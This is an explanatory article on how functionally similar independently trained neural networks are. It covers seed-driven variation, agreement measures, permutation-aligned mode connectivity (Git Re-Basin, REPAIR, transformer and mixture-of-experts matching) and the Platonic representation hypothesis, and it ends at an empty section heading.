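# How functionally similar independently trained neural networks turn out to be

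## What can differ between two training runs, and how similarity is measured

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. It turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the opening words of a sentence, into an output, such as a label for the photograph or a probability for each possible next word. The weights are arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by its weights, applies a simple nonlinear rule, and passes the result to the next layer. A training program finds the weights by gradually correcting them. The program makes random choices, so two runs with the same instructions produce different networks. The two networks usually score about equally well on a test, but researchers disagree about whether they are alike in any deeper sense.

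Training starts from random weights. The program runs the network on a small batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that grows as the outputs move away from the correct answers. It then computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. The optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, uses the gradient to shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. The program repeats this for thousands or millions of batches, often going through the whole dataset several times (one pass is an epoch). A language model trains the same way on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the correct answer at each position is the next token.

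### Where two runs part

Two training runs can differ in their recipe, which is everything that someone chose on purpose: the architecture (the number, size and type of the layers), the data, the optimizer, the learning rate and the length of training. Using a different collection of text changes the recipe, but going through the same text in a different order does not.

The remaining differences are accidental, and most come from the seed, a number that starts a pseudorandom number generator. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) lists what the generator typically controls: the starting weights, often the assignment of training examples to batches, and, under a technique called dropout, which neurons the program switches off at each step. In image work the program may also crop or flip each picture at random. But reusing a seed does not guarantee the same network. Bethard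 points to TensorFlow, a widely used software library with a history of giving different results from the same seed, especially on graphics processors. The cause lies in the low-level code. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) examines cuDNN, a library that does the arithmetic on these processors and by default gives up exact repeatability for speed. In one test, a single cuDNN operation varied by 0.003%, and forcing it to repeat exactly made it about 15% slower.

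Summers and Dinneen found that each source of randomness alone caused about as much variation as all of them together. They trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. For each source, and for several combinations, they trained 100 networks while holding every other source fixed. The standard deviation of the accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the starting weights varied, 0.25 when only the data order varied, 0.22 when only cuDNN's rounding varied, and 0.26 when everything varied at once. Pairs of networks gave different answers on 10.5% to 10.7% of the test pictures, whichever source varied.

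To find the smallest change that would have the same effect, Summers and Dinneen then altered one weight in the first layer by a single bit, the least a 32-bit number can change, and kept everything else identical. The altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.18 points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three, though both ended near 90%. Across 100 such runs, pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of the pictures. In networks with no hidden layer, a one-bit change left every test prediction the same, but a single hidden layer was enough for the change to be amplified. The effects of the different sources of randomness therefore don't add up, because each source triggers the same amplification. The variation also doesn't depend entirely on the first steps of training. When Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs and only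 then introduced randomness, the final spread was nearly as wide.

That 2021 experiment used small networks. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) repeated it on language models with 300 million weights, trained on 200 million tokens of web text. The hardware was exactly repeatable, so the only sources of randomness were the starting weights and the data order. Over five runs per condition, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 with both varied, 0.0076 with only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 with only the data order varied. If the two sources contributed separately, their variances would add, and the standard deviation with both varied would be about 0.0105. Five runs estimate a standard deviation only to within about a third, so these results alone cannot rule that out. They agree with the 2021 experiment, which is stronger evidence because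 it had 100 runs per condition.

Models with similar losses can still differ considerably. Kim and colleagues also built ensembles, predictors that average the outputs of several models. Their fitted curve predicts a loss of about 3.60 for a single model of this size, while an ensemble of three got below 3.43. That improvement is about twenty times the seed-to-seed standard deviation, and averaging three identical models would have given no improvement. Varying only the starting weights or only the data order gave most of the benefit, with data order slightly ahead.

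Runs that differ only in data order share their starting weights, so they are not independent in the strict sense. Independent runs start from separately drawn weights and share no checkpoint (a saved copy of the network partway through training). Even a large set of independent runs covers only part of what could vary. Bethard warns that changing only the seed yields "a small biased slice" of the models an architecture can produce, since the learning rate and every other setting stay fixed.

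### What there is to compare

The most literal comparison subtracts one network's weights from the other's, but it misleads because many settings of the weights compute the same function. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes no output, and nothing makes two runs order their neurons the same way. Even within one run, the weights can keep drifting after the outputs have nearly settled. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, followed Pythia, a public family of language models with saved checkpoints, through 10,000 late steps of training. The squared distance between the weights at the start and end of an interval grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The squared distance between the models' outputs, measured by the log-probabilities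 they gave to 10,000 texts, grew only as about the 0.15th to 0.33rd power of the number of steps, depending on the model's size.

A layer's representations are the vectors of activations it produces for each input. Their coordinates are also arbitrary, so comparing them requires first deciding which transformations to ignore. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists, for each measure it reviews, the transformations that leave the score unchanged. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores from 0 to 1 how alike two sets of representations are in their pairwise similarities, and it ignores rotations and uniform rescaling. Stitching instead joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained connector and tests whether the combined network still works.

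Outputs can be compared without alignment, since the label "cat" means the same thing in both networks. The measured similarity depends on the choice of inputs. Two networks may agree on new examples of the kind they trained on but disagree on out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind rare or absent in the training data. Klabunde and colleagues caution that high agreement may only mean that the inputs were easy, and that out-of-distribution inputs tend to amplify differences.

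Finally, a researcher can train both networks further on the same new data and see whether they change in the same way. Two networks that give the same outputs may still change differently, because the gradients depend on the weights, which may be very different.

Two networks are functionally similar if they produce similar outputs on both familiar and out-of-distribution inputs. Comparing them only on familiar inputs supports a weaker claim. Their weights and representations can provide evidence about functional similarity. How they behave after further training is a separate question, because training changes the function each network computes.

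*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines both kinds of similarity in terms of information. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the representations in two networks and Y the answer to a task. The representations are functionally similar for that task when I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0, which means that once one is known, the other adds no information about the answer. Representational similarity is the same condition with the whole input X in place of Y, so it guarantees functional similarity on every task whose answer can be computed from the input. Functional similarity on a task does not guarantee representational similarity, because two networks that separate cats from dogs equally well may have discarded different information about the background.

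Klabunde and colleagues note that similar-looking representations can yield different outputs. This is compatible with Almudévar and Ortega's claim, which assumes an ideal decoder that extracts all the information present. The later layers of a real network have their own particular weights and may not extract all of it, and a similarity score may overlook a difference on which those layers depend. According to Klabunde and colleagues, the inference for real networks runs only one way, from outputs to representations. If the outputs differ substantially, the representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole gap.

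### Measuring agreement in outputs

The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which two models give different answers. Suppose two classifiers sort pictures into ten classes, each with 95% accuracy. If they are identical, they disagree on 0% of the pictures. If their errors are independent and each wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the nine wrong classes, both are right on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the pictures and make the same mistake on 0.05 × 0.05 ÷ 9, or about 0.03%. They disagree on the remaining 9.7%. If they never err on the same picture, they disagree on 10%, the maximum for these accuracies. In general, for error rates e and e′, the disagreement rate lies between |e − e′| and e + e′, capped at 100%.

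Because of this ceiling, a disagreement rate is hard to interpret without the models' accuracies. Ten percent is the maximum possible disagreement for these two classifiers, but it would be close agreement for two classifiers that are each right half the time. The runs that Summers and Dinneen trained show the same thing on real data. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the runs' accuracies.

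| Network and dataset | Accuracy | Disagreement between runs | If errors were independent | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-layer network, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 90.0% | 10.7% | 18.9% | 20.0% |
| 18-layer network, ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 71.9% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 56.2% |
| Small network, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.14% | 0.56% | 1.71% | 1.72% |

ImageNet has the highest disagreement rate of the three, but its runs are more similar to one another than the CIFAR-10 runs are when disagreement is measured relative to what independent errors would produce. No pair comes near either extreme.

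These figures all compare pairs of networks, which can understate disagreement in a larger group. If ten classifiers are each 95% accurate and never get the same picture wrong, any two disagree on 10% of pictures, but the full group disagrees on 50%. Klabunde and colleagues list a separate measure for this, called ambiguity, which is the share of inputs on which at least two members of a set disagree.

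Error consistency asks a narrower question: do two models fail on the same inputs? *Beyond accuracy* (2020), a study that compared image classifiers with human observers, measures it by Cohen's kappa on right and wrong answers:

κ = (observed overlap − overlap expected by chance) ÷ (1 − overlap expected by chance)

The overlap is the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong. For two classifiers that are each 95% accurate, the overlap expected by chance is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%. If the observed overlap is 95%, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. Kappa is zero if the errors coincide as often as expected by chance, one if they coincide entirely, and negative if they coincide less often than expected by chance.

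Kappa can be above zero just because some inputs are harder than others, although *Beyond accuracy* takes a positive kappa as a sign of similar strategies. Suppose that 90% of the pictures are easy and both classifiers always get them right, while on the other 10% each guesses correctly half the time, independently of the other. Each is then 95% accurate, they are both right or both wrong on 95% of the pictures, and kappa is again 0.47, even though they have only the set of hard pictures in common.

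Kappa can also be computed on the predicted classes themselves, which is easy to confuse with error consistency. With ten equally common classes, two classifiers that answer at random agree 10% of the time. Measured against that baseline, the pair with independent errors and 9.7% disagreement has a kappa of about 0.89, although its error consistency is zero.

Both measures look only at a model's top answer. A language model puts out a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the standard way to compare two such distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

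KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) · log₂ [p(s) ÷ q(s)], summed over all tokens s

Suppose one model gives three possible next tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The models agree on the most likely token, but the KL divergence between their distributions is about 0.039 bits. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical. It also depends on the order of comparison, and swapping these two models changes it slightly, to 0.042 bits.

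Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measure how much the seed matters. They treat the training recipe as defining a probability distribution over finished models, draw pairs that differ only in seed, and average the KL divergence over pairs and over contexts in real text. They prefer this to the older method of correlating the probabilities that two models give to the actual next tokens, because correlation can misjudge how similar the models are. For example, two untrained models both output nearly uniform distributions, so they are almost the same, yet their correlation is close to zero. Two models that merely reproduce word frequencies, one more sharply than the other, correlate almost perfectly even though their distributions differ. However, KL divergence only works when the models split text into the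 same tokens. Because an average can hide differences between kinds of tokens, Fehlauer and colleagues also compute the divergence separately by token frequency, part of speech and predictability.

To find out what size of divergence to expect, Kishino and colleagues measure it per byte of text and estimate it from the probabilities of whole texts, so they can compare models with different vocabularies. Fully trained Pythia models of 410 million weights that differ only in seed are about 0.1 bits per byte apart, on text with an entropy of about 0.71 bits per byte. Pythia models of different sizes are between 0.15 and 1.7 apart. The median distance is 0.40 between a downloaded model and its fine-tuned version (produced by a shorter round of further training), and 2.2 between randomly paired models of unrelated types. The seed figure is probably slightly too low, since they excluded two of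 the nine seeds because of spikes in the training loss.

Some researchers hold that independent runs find the same solution and differ only in the order of their neurons. Others hold that networks converge on one representation of the data wherever they start. A third group disagrees with both and holds that many different functions satisfy the recipe and the test equally well, and that the seed determines which one a run learns. A fourth group treats each run as a draw from a stable distribution that the recipe fixes, so single networks vary but the statistics of many do not. Which view is right determines whether an inspector who has only the final weights can use tests on one model to learn about another from the same recipe. It also determines whether the weights could identify the particular run that produced them or only the kind of run.

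## The view that independent runs find the same solution up to a reordering of neurons

Independent runs often have nearly identical loss curves and similar final scores. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) suggest in *Git Re-Basin* that training has a hidden invariance that would explain this. On their account, the weights of two runs differ mainly because the order of the neurons is arbitrary. If the neurons in one network were reordered to match the other, the two networks would lie close together in a single low-loss region. Researchers could then pair each neuron in one model with its counterpart in another, and a finding about the first model would carry over to the second.

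### A network and its reordered twin

The smallest example has one input, two hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies the input by its input weight and applies the ReLU rule, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the sum of the two results, each multiplied by an output weight. Network A has input weights 1 and −1, and its output weights are the same. For an input of 3, the first neuron produces 3 and the second produces 0, so the output is 3. For an input of −3, the first produces 0 and the second produces 3, so the output is 3 × −1 = −3. The network computes f(x) = x.

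Network B has the same two neurons in the opposite order, so its input weights are −1 and 1 and its output weights are −1 and 1. It also computes f(x) = x. Averaging the weights of A and B gives four zeros, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. If the data consist of x = 1 and x = −1 and the correct answer is x, the mean squared loss is 0 for A and B and 1 for the averaged network.

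A fraction α of the way along the straight line from A to B, the network computes (1 − 2α)²x. Its loss is 16α²(1 − α)², which reaches 0.56 a quarter of the way along and 1 at the midpoint, then falls back to 0 at B. Swapping B's neurons before drawing the line makes B's weights identical to A's, so the loss stays at 0 all the way along.

The loss barrier measures this rise:

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α from 0 to 1 of { L((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂) − [(1 − α)L(θ₁) + αL(θ₂)] }

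Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two networks and L is the loss. Subtracting the α-weighted average of the endpoint losses keeps a difference in quality between the two networks from counting as a barrier. The barrier between A and B is 1, and after the swap it is 0. Two networks have linear mode connectivity when the barrier between them is close to zero. A trained network's position in the space of weights is usually called a "mode".

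A layer of d neurons can be ordered in d! ways, and the counts for different layers multiply. Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10^3498 orderings for a plain network with three layers of 512 neurons, and about 10^55109 for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier. Two runs that learned exactly the same neurons would therefore almost never store them in the same order, so a high barrier between two unaligned networks is very weak evidence that they found different solutions.

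### From curved paths to a conjecture

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) traces work on connecting trained networks to two groups in 2018, both of which used curves. Garipov and colleagues joined independently trained image classifiers with simple curves, such as a chain of straight segments. Draxler and colleagues started from the straight line between two networks, inserted intermediate points and adjusted them until the loss along the whole path was low. Both groups used networks trained on small images, mainly from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

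Yao and colleagues have since built such paths for an image generator trained on photographs of flowers and for NanoCLIP, a small model that matches pictures to captions. Their procedure moves a few layers of one network a short way towards the other, rescales the weights to their original spread, trains the result until the loss is low again, and repeats. It failed when they moved all the layers at once.

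Curved low-loss paths between trained networks are evidence that good networks form a connected region, but only weak evidence that two runs found the same solution. The search for a path trains the networks along it, and the path could pass through many different networks with low loss.

Linear mode connectivity requires the path between two networks to be straight. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues studied it in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) and, according to *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023), coined the term. They came to the subject from pruning, the removal of weights from a network. They trained one network for a while, copied it, and finished training the copies separately with different random choices. According to *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022), copies that shared the first epochs of training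 ended up in the same linearly connected region. But these copies are not independent runs, because they started from a shared checkpoint with their neurons already in the same order.

In 2021 Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that fully independent runs would also be linearly connected once their neurons are suitably reordered. The conjecture covers sufficiently wide networks, meaning those with many neurons per layer. They proposed that training such a network lands, with high probability, in a set of solutions that can each be reordered so that the barrier between any two is about zero. If this is right, the solutions that training finds lie in roughly one valley of the loss landscape, repeated once for every possible ordering of the neurons.

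Entezari and colleagues searched for good reorderings using simulated annealing, a random search that becomes less likely to accept worse reorderings as it proceeds. For very wide plain networks trained on handwritten digits, they got the barrier close to zero. In the rest of their evidence, as summarized in *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022), the barrier shrinks as networks get wider, grows sharply as they get deeper, and is already large for networks of more than a few layers.

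One can prove a version of the claim for linear networks, which *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) considers. These networks apply no nonlinear function, so the whole network is a product of weight matrices. If there are two weight matrices, both invertible, then inserting any invertible matrix followed by its inverse between them leaves the product unchanged, and all the zero-loss solutions are related in this way. Invertible matrices form two separate families, one with positive determinants and one with negative, and any continuous path between the families passes through a matrix that has no inverse. The solutions can therefore split into two disconnected pieces. Swapping two neurons flips the sign of the determinant and moves a network from one piece to the other, so all the solutions are connected up to reordering, although the path need not be straight.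 Real networks are nonlinear, so the proof does not cover them.

### Matching neurons by their weights

Trying every ordering is hopeless, so Ainsworth and colleagues developed three ways to find a good one. The fastest, weight matching, uses no data at all. It looks for the reordering of network B that brings its weights as close as possible to network A's, measured by the sum of squared differences. Reordering does not change the size of B's weights, so this is the same as making the dot product of the two lists of weights as large as possible. Write A₁, …, A_L and B₁, …, B_L for the weight matrices, and P₁, …, P_{L−1} for the matrices that reorder each hidden layer of B. The quantity to maximize is

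⟨A₁, P₁B₁⟩ + ⟨A₂, P₂B₂P₁ᵀ⟩ + … + ⟨A_L, B_L P_{L−1}ᵀ⟩

where the angle brackets mean "multiply the two matrices entry by entry and add everything up". Each P occurs in two neighbouring terms, because moving a neuron moves both its incoming and its outgoing weights. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that this coupling makes the full problem NP-hard for networks with more than two weight matrices, so they settle for an approximation. If every layer except one keeps its current order, the problem becomes an ordinary assignment problem, like pairing workers with jobs from a table of scores, and fast exact methods for that have existed for decades. The algorithm runs as follows:

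1. Leave every layer of B in its original order.
2. Visit the hidden layers one at a time, in random order. For layer ℓ, compute the table A_ℓ P_{ℓ−1} B_ℓᵀ + A_{ℓ+1}ᵀ P_{ℓ+1} B_{ℓ+1}. The entry in row i and column j measures how well neuron i of A agrees with neuron j of B, counting both incoming and outgoing weights.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, and reorder layer ℓ of B accordingly.
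4. Keep going through the layers until no order changes.

For the two-neuron networks above, the table has −2 on the diagonal and 2 elsewhere. Keeping the order gives a score of −4 and swapping the neurons gives 4, so the algorithm swaps them. The algorithm always stops, usually within seconds or a few minutes, but it may not find the best ordering.

The second method, activation matching, runs the training data through both networks and pairs neurons that respond alike. The third searches for the ordering by gradient descent on the loss of the averaged network. It gave the lowest barriers but required far more computation. Weight matching did about as well as activation matching, which is surprising because it uses no input data.

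With these tools Ainsworth and colleagues reported the first zero-barrier line between independently trained ResNets, image classifiers in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. The networks were ResNet-20s trained on CIFAR-10, with layers 32 times the standard width. Widening every layer 32 times multiplies nearly all the weights by 32², which takes a ResNet-20 from about 0.27 million weights to roughly 280 million, for a dataset of 50,000 small training pictures. They did not reach zero barrier at ordinary widths. On ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier considerably, and they suggested that wider networks would remove the rest. Jordan and colleagues point out that the ResNets also used layer normalization, which rescales each layer's activations one input at a time, instead of the batch normalization that is standard in ResNets.

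In plain networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the barrier after matching was high at the start and fell gradually during training, so the similarity comes from training. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of good solutions that no reordering can connect, which shows that the network's architecture alone cannot guarantee a single valley. The pair does not refute the conjecture, because ordinary training did not produce it and the conjecture concerns only solutions that training finds.

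It is less clear why width matters so much. On this view, the natural explanation is that a wide layer has room for nearly every useful neuron, so each neuron in one run has a close match in the other. A theorem by Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, suggests an explanation less favorable to the view. It covers networks with one hidden layer, and only zero-loss solutions whose weights stay within the size limits that a given optimizer tends to impose. If the network is wide enough, one can merge neurons that switch on for the same training inputs and have output weights of the same sign, without raising the loss, until at most half the neurons are in use. A simple path then joins any two of these reduced solutions, after a suitable reordering of neurons.

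The argument relies on extra width and does not require the two networks to have similar neurons. The required width is enormous. For two of the four optimizers the theorem covers, it is four times the number of ways a neuron can divide the training inputs into those that switch it on and those that don't. The theorem therefore does not explain the ResNet result, but it shows that extra width can connect two networks without making them alike.

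### Variance collapse

Even well-matched networks fail when averaged if they are deep. Jordan and colleagues found the cause in the activations of the averaged network, which vary less and less from input to input as one moves through the layers. Take a matched pair of neurons in the first layer, with activations X₁ and X₂ of equal variance and correlation ρ (both measured before the nonlinear rule). The averaged neuron computes (X₁ + X₂)/2, and its variance is

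Var = (1 + ρ)/2 · Var(X₁)

If matched neurons were true copies, their correlation ρ would be 1 and averaging them would preserve all the variance. Jordan and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.4 for typical matched pairs, which leaves 70% of the variance. If each later layer lost the same share, ten layers would leave 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The calculation is exact only for the first layer, but measurements show the same trend. In a 35-layer plain network the variance had fallen almost to zero by the last layer, and in ResNet-50 it had shrunk more than tenfold. A network whose last layers barely react to the input cannot tell images apart.

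Their correction, REPAIR, rescales and shifts each neuron of the averaged network so that its mean and standard deviation equal the averages of the two original neurons' values. If the original neurons have a correlation of 0.4, the scale factor in the first layer is 1/√0.7, or about 1.2. REPAIR does not change the matching or use further training by gradient descent.

REPAIR cut the barrier for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 90%, to 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. An earlier method, which could match one neuron to a weighted mixture of several, had left a barrier of 16 points. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, REPAIR cut the barrier from 76% to 20%. Both networks have standard designs, and REPAIR achieved the low barrier on ResNet-18 without making the network 32 times wider.

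The result counts both for and against the view. Much of the apparent disagreement between deep networks came from a fault in averaging that a simple rescaling fixes. But the rescaled network no longer lies on the straight line between the two originals, so REPAIR does not strictly remove the loss barrier as defined above. The best-matched neurons also have a correlation of only 0.4, so the networks are similar enough to average but far from being the same solution with its neurons reordered.

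### Whether one ordering serves many runs

If three networks were the same solution in three different orders, aligning the second and third to the first would also align them with each other. Pairwise tests do not check this. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes weak linear connectivity, where each pair of networks has some reordering that linearly connects them, from strong linear connectivity, where a single reordering of each network linearly connects it to all the others. The Entezari conjecture is about the strong kind because it assigns one reordering to each solution, but earlier evidence supported only the weak kind.

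The same paper reports two results in favour of the stronger claim. A single reordering matched two networks at each step of training, and likewise at each step of pruning, so a pairing of neurons can persist over a whole run. In interpolations among three networks, the barriers fell as the networks got wider, which the paper presents as the first evidence that strong connectivity may hold under some conditions.

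Merging larger groups of networks has proved difficult. Git Re-Basin includes a procedure that repeatedly reorders the neurons of one network to match the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that the average of unaligned networks usually performs badly and may lie outside any low-loss region, so the procedure can align good networks to a poor target. It proposes merging networks in pairs, then merging the merged pairs, so that eight networks take three rounds. This takes more computation but never requires a single ordering that works for all the networks.

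### Mixture-of-experts models and transformers

The experiments so far used image classifiers, mostly small ones. Current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Feed-forward layers are ordinary hidden layers that process each token separately, and attention layers pass information between tokens. Many large models replace the feed-forward layer with a mixture of experts, a set of small networks plus a gate that sets how much each one contributes to the output for a given input.

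In a mixture of experts, the experts can be reordered as well as the neurons. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* that, apart from degenerate cases and symmetries inside the experts, the only changes that preserve the function are reordering the experts and adding a constant to all the gate's weights, and the constant has no effect on the loss barrier. Their method pairs the experts by comparing either their gate weights or their internal weights, then applies weight matching to the neurons inside each pair. They tested it on image classifiers with two, four or six transformer layers, trained on CIFAR-10, with a mixture of experts in place of one feed-forward layer. Matching reduced the barrier to between 4% and 11% of its unaligned size, but pairing the wrong experts could leave it almost as high as with no matching.

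Tran and colleagues also found straight low-loss lines between 12-layer models, including a classifier trained on ImageNet and GPT-2-style language models trained on WikiText-103 and the One Billion Word benchmark. But the models in each comparison shared most of their weights, because the researchers took one trained transformer, replaced some layers with randomly initialized experts, and trained only those experts, with several seeds. These models are therefore closer to the branched copies of Frankle and colleagues than to independent runs.

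Attention layers raise a different difficulty, because reordering is not the only change that preserves a network's function. In the two-neuron example, doubling a neuron's input weight and halving its output weight leaves its function unchanged. Averaging the rescaled neuron with the original gives an input weight of 1.5 and an output weight of 0.75, so the averaged neuron returns 1.125x where the other two return x. Attention has a much larger family of such changes. Each attention head has a query matrix and a key matrix, whose product determines how much each token attends to every other, and a value matrix and an output matrix, whose product determines what information moves. Since only the products matter, one can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and cancel it in the key matrix.

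Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, work out which of these changes still cancel under rotary position encoding, used in many current language models. This encoding inserts a rotation between queries and keys that depends on the distance between the two tokens, so only matrices that commute with those rotations still cancel. The remaining changes are a rotation and a rescaling of each pair of coordinates.

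One matching method for transformers pairs the attention heads first, then finds the best matrices to insert within each pair so that their effects cancel and the function is preserved. On six-layer transformers with a newly trained first attention layer, the full method reduced the loss barrier to roughly 7–12% of its unaligned size, averaged over ten pairs of models, while reordering the heads alone left 62–91%. For transformers, the view would therefore have to be that independent runs find the same solution up to every change that preserves the function, and reordering is a small part of that.

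The test closest to real independence re-initialized and retrained every attention and feed-forward block. Straight low-loss lines then appeared only on small datasets, and not on ImageNet, Enwik8, WikiText-103 or One Billion Word, although Tran and colleagues tried many head orderings and seeds. They suggest that large datasets and large models make the loss landscape too complex. Model size alone cannot explain the results. Going by the layer sizes, the ImageNet and One Billion Word models had about 85 million weights in their attention and feed-forward blocks and the Enwik8 model about 38 million, but the WikiText-103 model had only about 5 million. The widened ResNet-20s were more than fifty times larger than the WikiText-103 model and still connected easily. The transformers that Tran and colleagues pretrained on small image datasets were smaller than the WikiText-103 model, with at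 most six layers and about 1.2 million weights in those blocks.

A failed search does not prove that no good alignment exists. As Tran and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has a complete list of the function-preserving changes across all the layers of a deep model, and no known method certifies that a given matching is the best one. In GPT-2 pretraining, Zhang and colleagues found a substantial loss barrier on the straight line between two unaligned models, even when the same optimizer had trained both, but they could join the models by a curved, low-loss path. They could also join a model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon, although the two models' weight matrices have visibly different statistics.

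In these experiments, the largest separately trained networks connected by a straight line with a near-zero barrier are the widened ResNet-20s of 2022, image classifiers with about 280 million weights. For transformers that share no trained blocks, the positive results are limited to small models trained on small datasets.

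## The view that networks converge on one representation of the data

Reordering neurons has not connected transformers trained separately on large datasets, but two networks can organize data similarly even if no neuron in one matches a neuron in the other. For example, both may place photographs of cats near photographs of dogs and far from photographs of trucks, whatever coordinates each uses. Some researchers hold that this similarity grows as networks improve, and that good networks come to represent the same inputs in the same way across random seeds and architectures, even when one network was trained only on pictures and the other only on text.

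### From convergent learning to the Platonic hypothesis

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) coined the term for cases where several networks learn largely the same features, either neuron by neuron or as small groups of neurons that together carry the same information. They trained four image classifiers on ImageNet with the same recipe but different starting weights, and all four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. For each neuron in one network, they then looked for the neuron in another whose activations correlated with it most strongly. In the first layer, 17% of neurons had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% over the next three layers and fell to 75% in the fifth.

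Groups of neurons matched better, at least early in the network. In the first layer, a weighted sum of about five neurons in one network predicted a neuron in the other fairly well, and in the second layer two or three were enough. In the next three layers the predictions were poor even when the sum could include every neuron, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether the representations differed or their method had failed. They concluded that independently trained networks share a core of features and that each also learns some rare ones the others lack.

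Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) hypothesize in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of data, such as images or text) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, photographs and captions are the shadows, and a good enough network recovers the world behind them from either one. Bansal and colleagues had already described an "Anna Karenina scenario" in 2021, in which all well-performing networks represent the world alike. The Platonic hypothesis adds that this common representation is a model of the reality behind the data.

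### Measuring agreement by shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues compare two networks by checking whether they give each input the same nearest neighbours. For an input i, let N_A(i) be the k other inputs whose representations are closest to it in network A, and let N_B(i) be the same for network B. The score is

average over all inputs i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| ÷ k

where the vertical bars count the inputs that both lists contain. To compare an image model with a language model, they use captioned pictures. The image model receives the picture and the language model receives the caption.

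Suppose there are five captioned pictures and k = 2. To keep the geometry simple, let each representation be a point on a circle, described by one angle.

| Input | Angle in A | Angle in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0° | 45° | dog, wolf | dog, car | 0.5 |
| Dog | 20° | 40° | wolf, cat | cat, car | 0.5 |
| Wolf | 30° | 0° | dog, cat | dog, cat | 1 |
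| Car | 80° | 70° | truck, wolf | truck, cat | 0.5 |
| Truck | 90° | 85° | car, wolf | car, cat | 0.5 |

The score is the average of the last column, 0.6. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that two unrelated networks score k ÷ (n − 1) on average for n inputs. That is 0.5 here, so 0.6 is little evidence that the networks are similar. With k = 1 the same two networks score 0.8 against a chance level of 0.25, and with k = 4 any two networks score 1. The score also ignores distance. The wolf is 10° from the dog in A and 40° from it in B, but its row still counts as full agreement.

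Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend. They argue that CKA is too strict because it also counts the similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

In its main experiment on images, "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, measuring how far each pair of models agreed on the 10 nearest neighbors of each photograph. It rated each model by the number of classification tasks, out of 19, on which it reached at least 80% of the best model's performance. Models that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another. But 60 of the 78 were ResNets with training sets that ranged from ordinary photographs to artificial images. The weaker models had probably often been trained on more unusual images, so the trend may reflect differences in training data as much as differences in ability.

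For image and language models, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, again with k = 10. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. The highest scores were about 0.16, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. At 0.16, the two models share fewer than two of an input's ten nearest neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a major difference that still needs explaining.

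The trend has held up only in part. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with 55 language models, many of them newer. Agreement with vision models kept rising to some extent as language models got better at predicting text or completing everyday scenarios, but it levelled off as they got better at tests of science, arithmetic, general knowledge and logic. On those tests, the old trend line predicted the newer models' agreement scores less accurately than their average would have. The study used only one family of vision models, so better vision models might still raise the scores. Enlarging the pool of captioned pictures to 15 million also cut the score for one pair of models from 0.135 to 0.008, partly because comparing ten nearest neighbours is a much finer test among millions of pictures than among a thousand.

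### Three arguments for convergence

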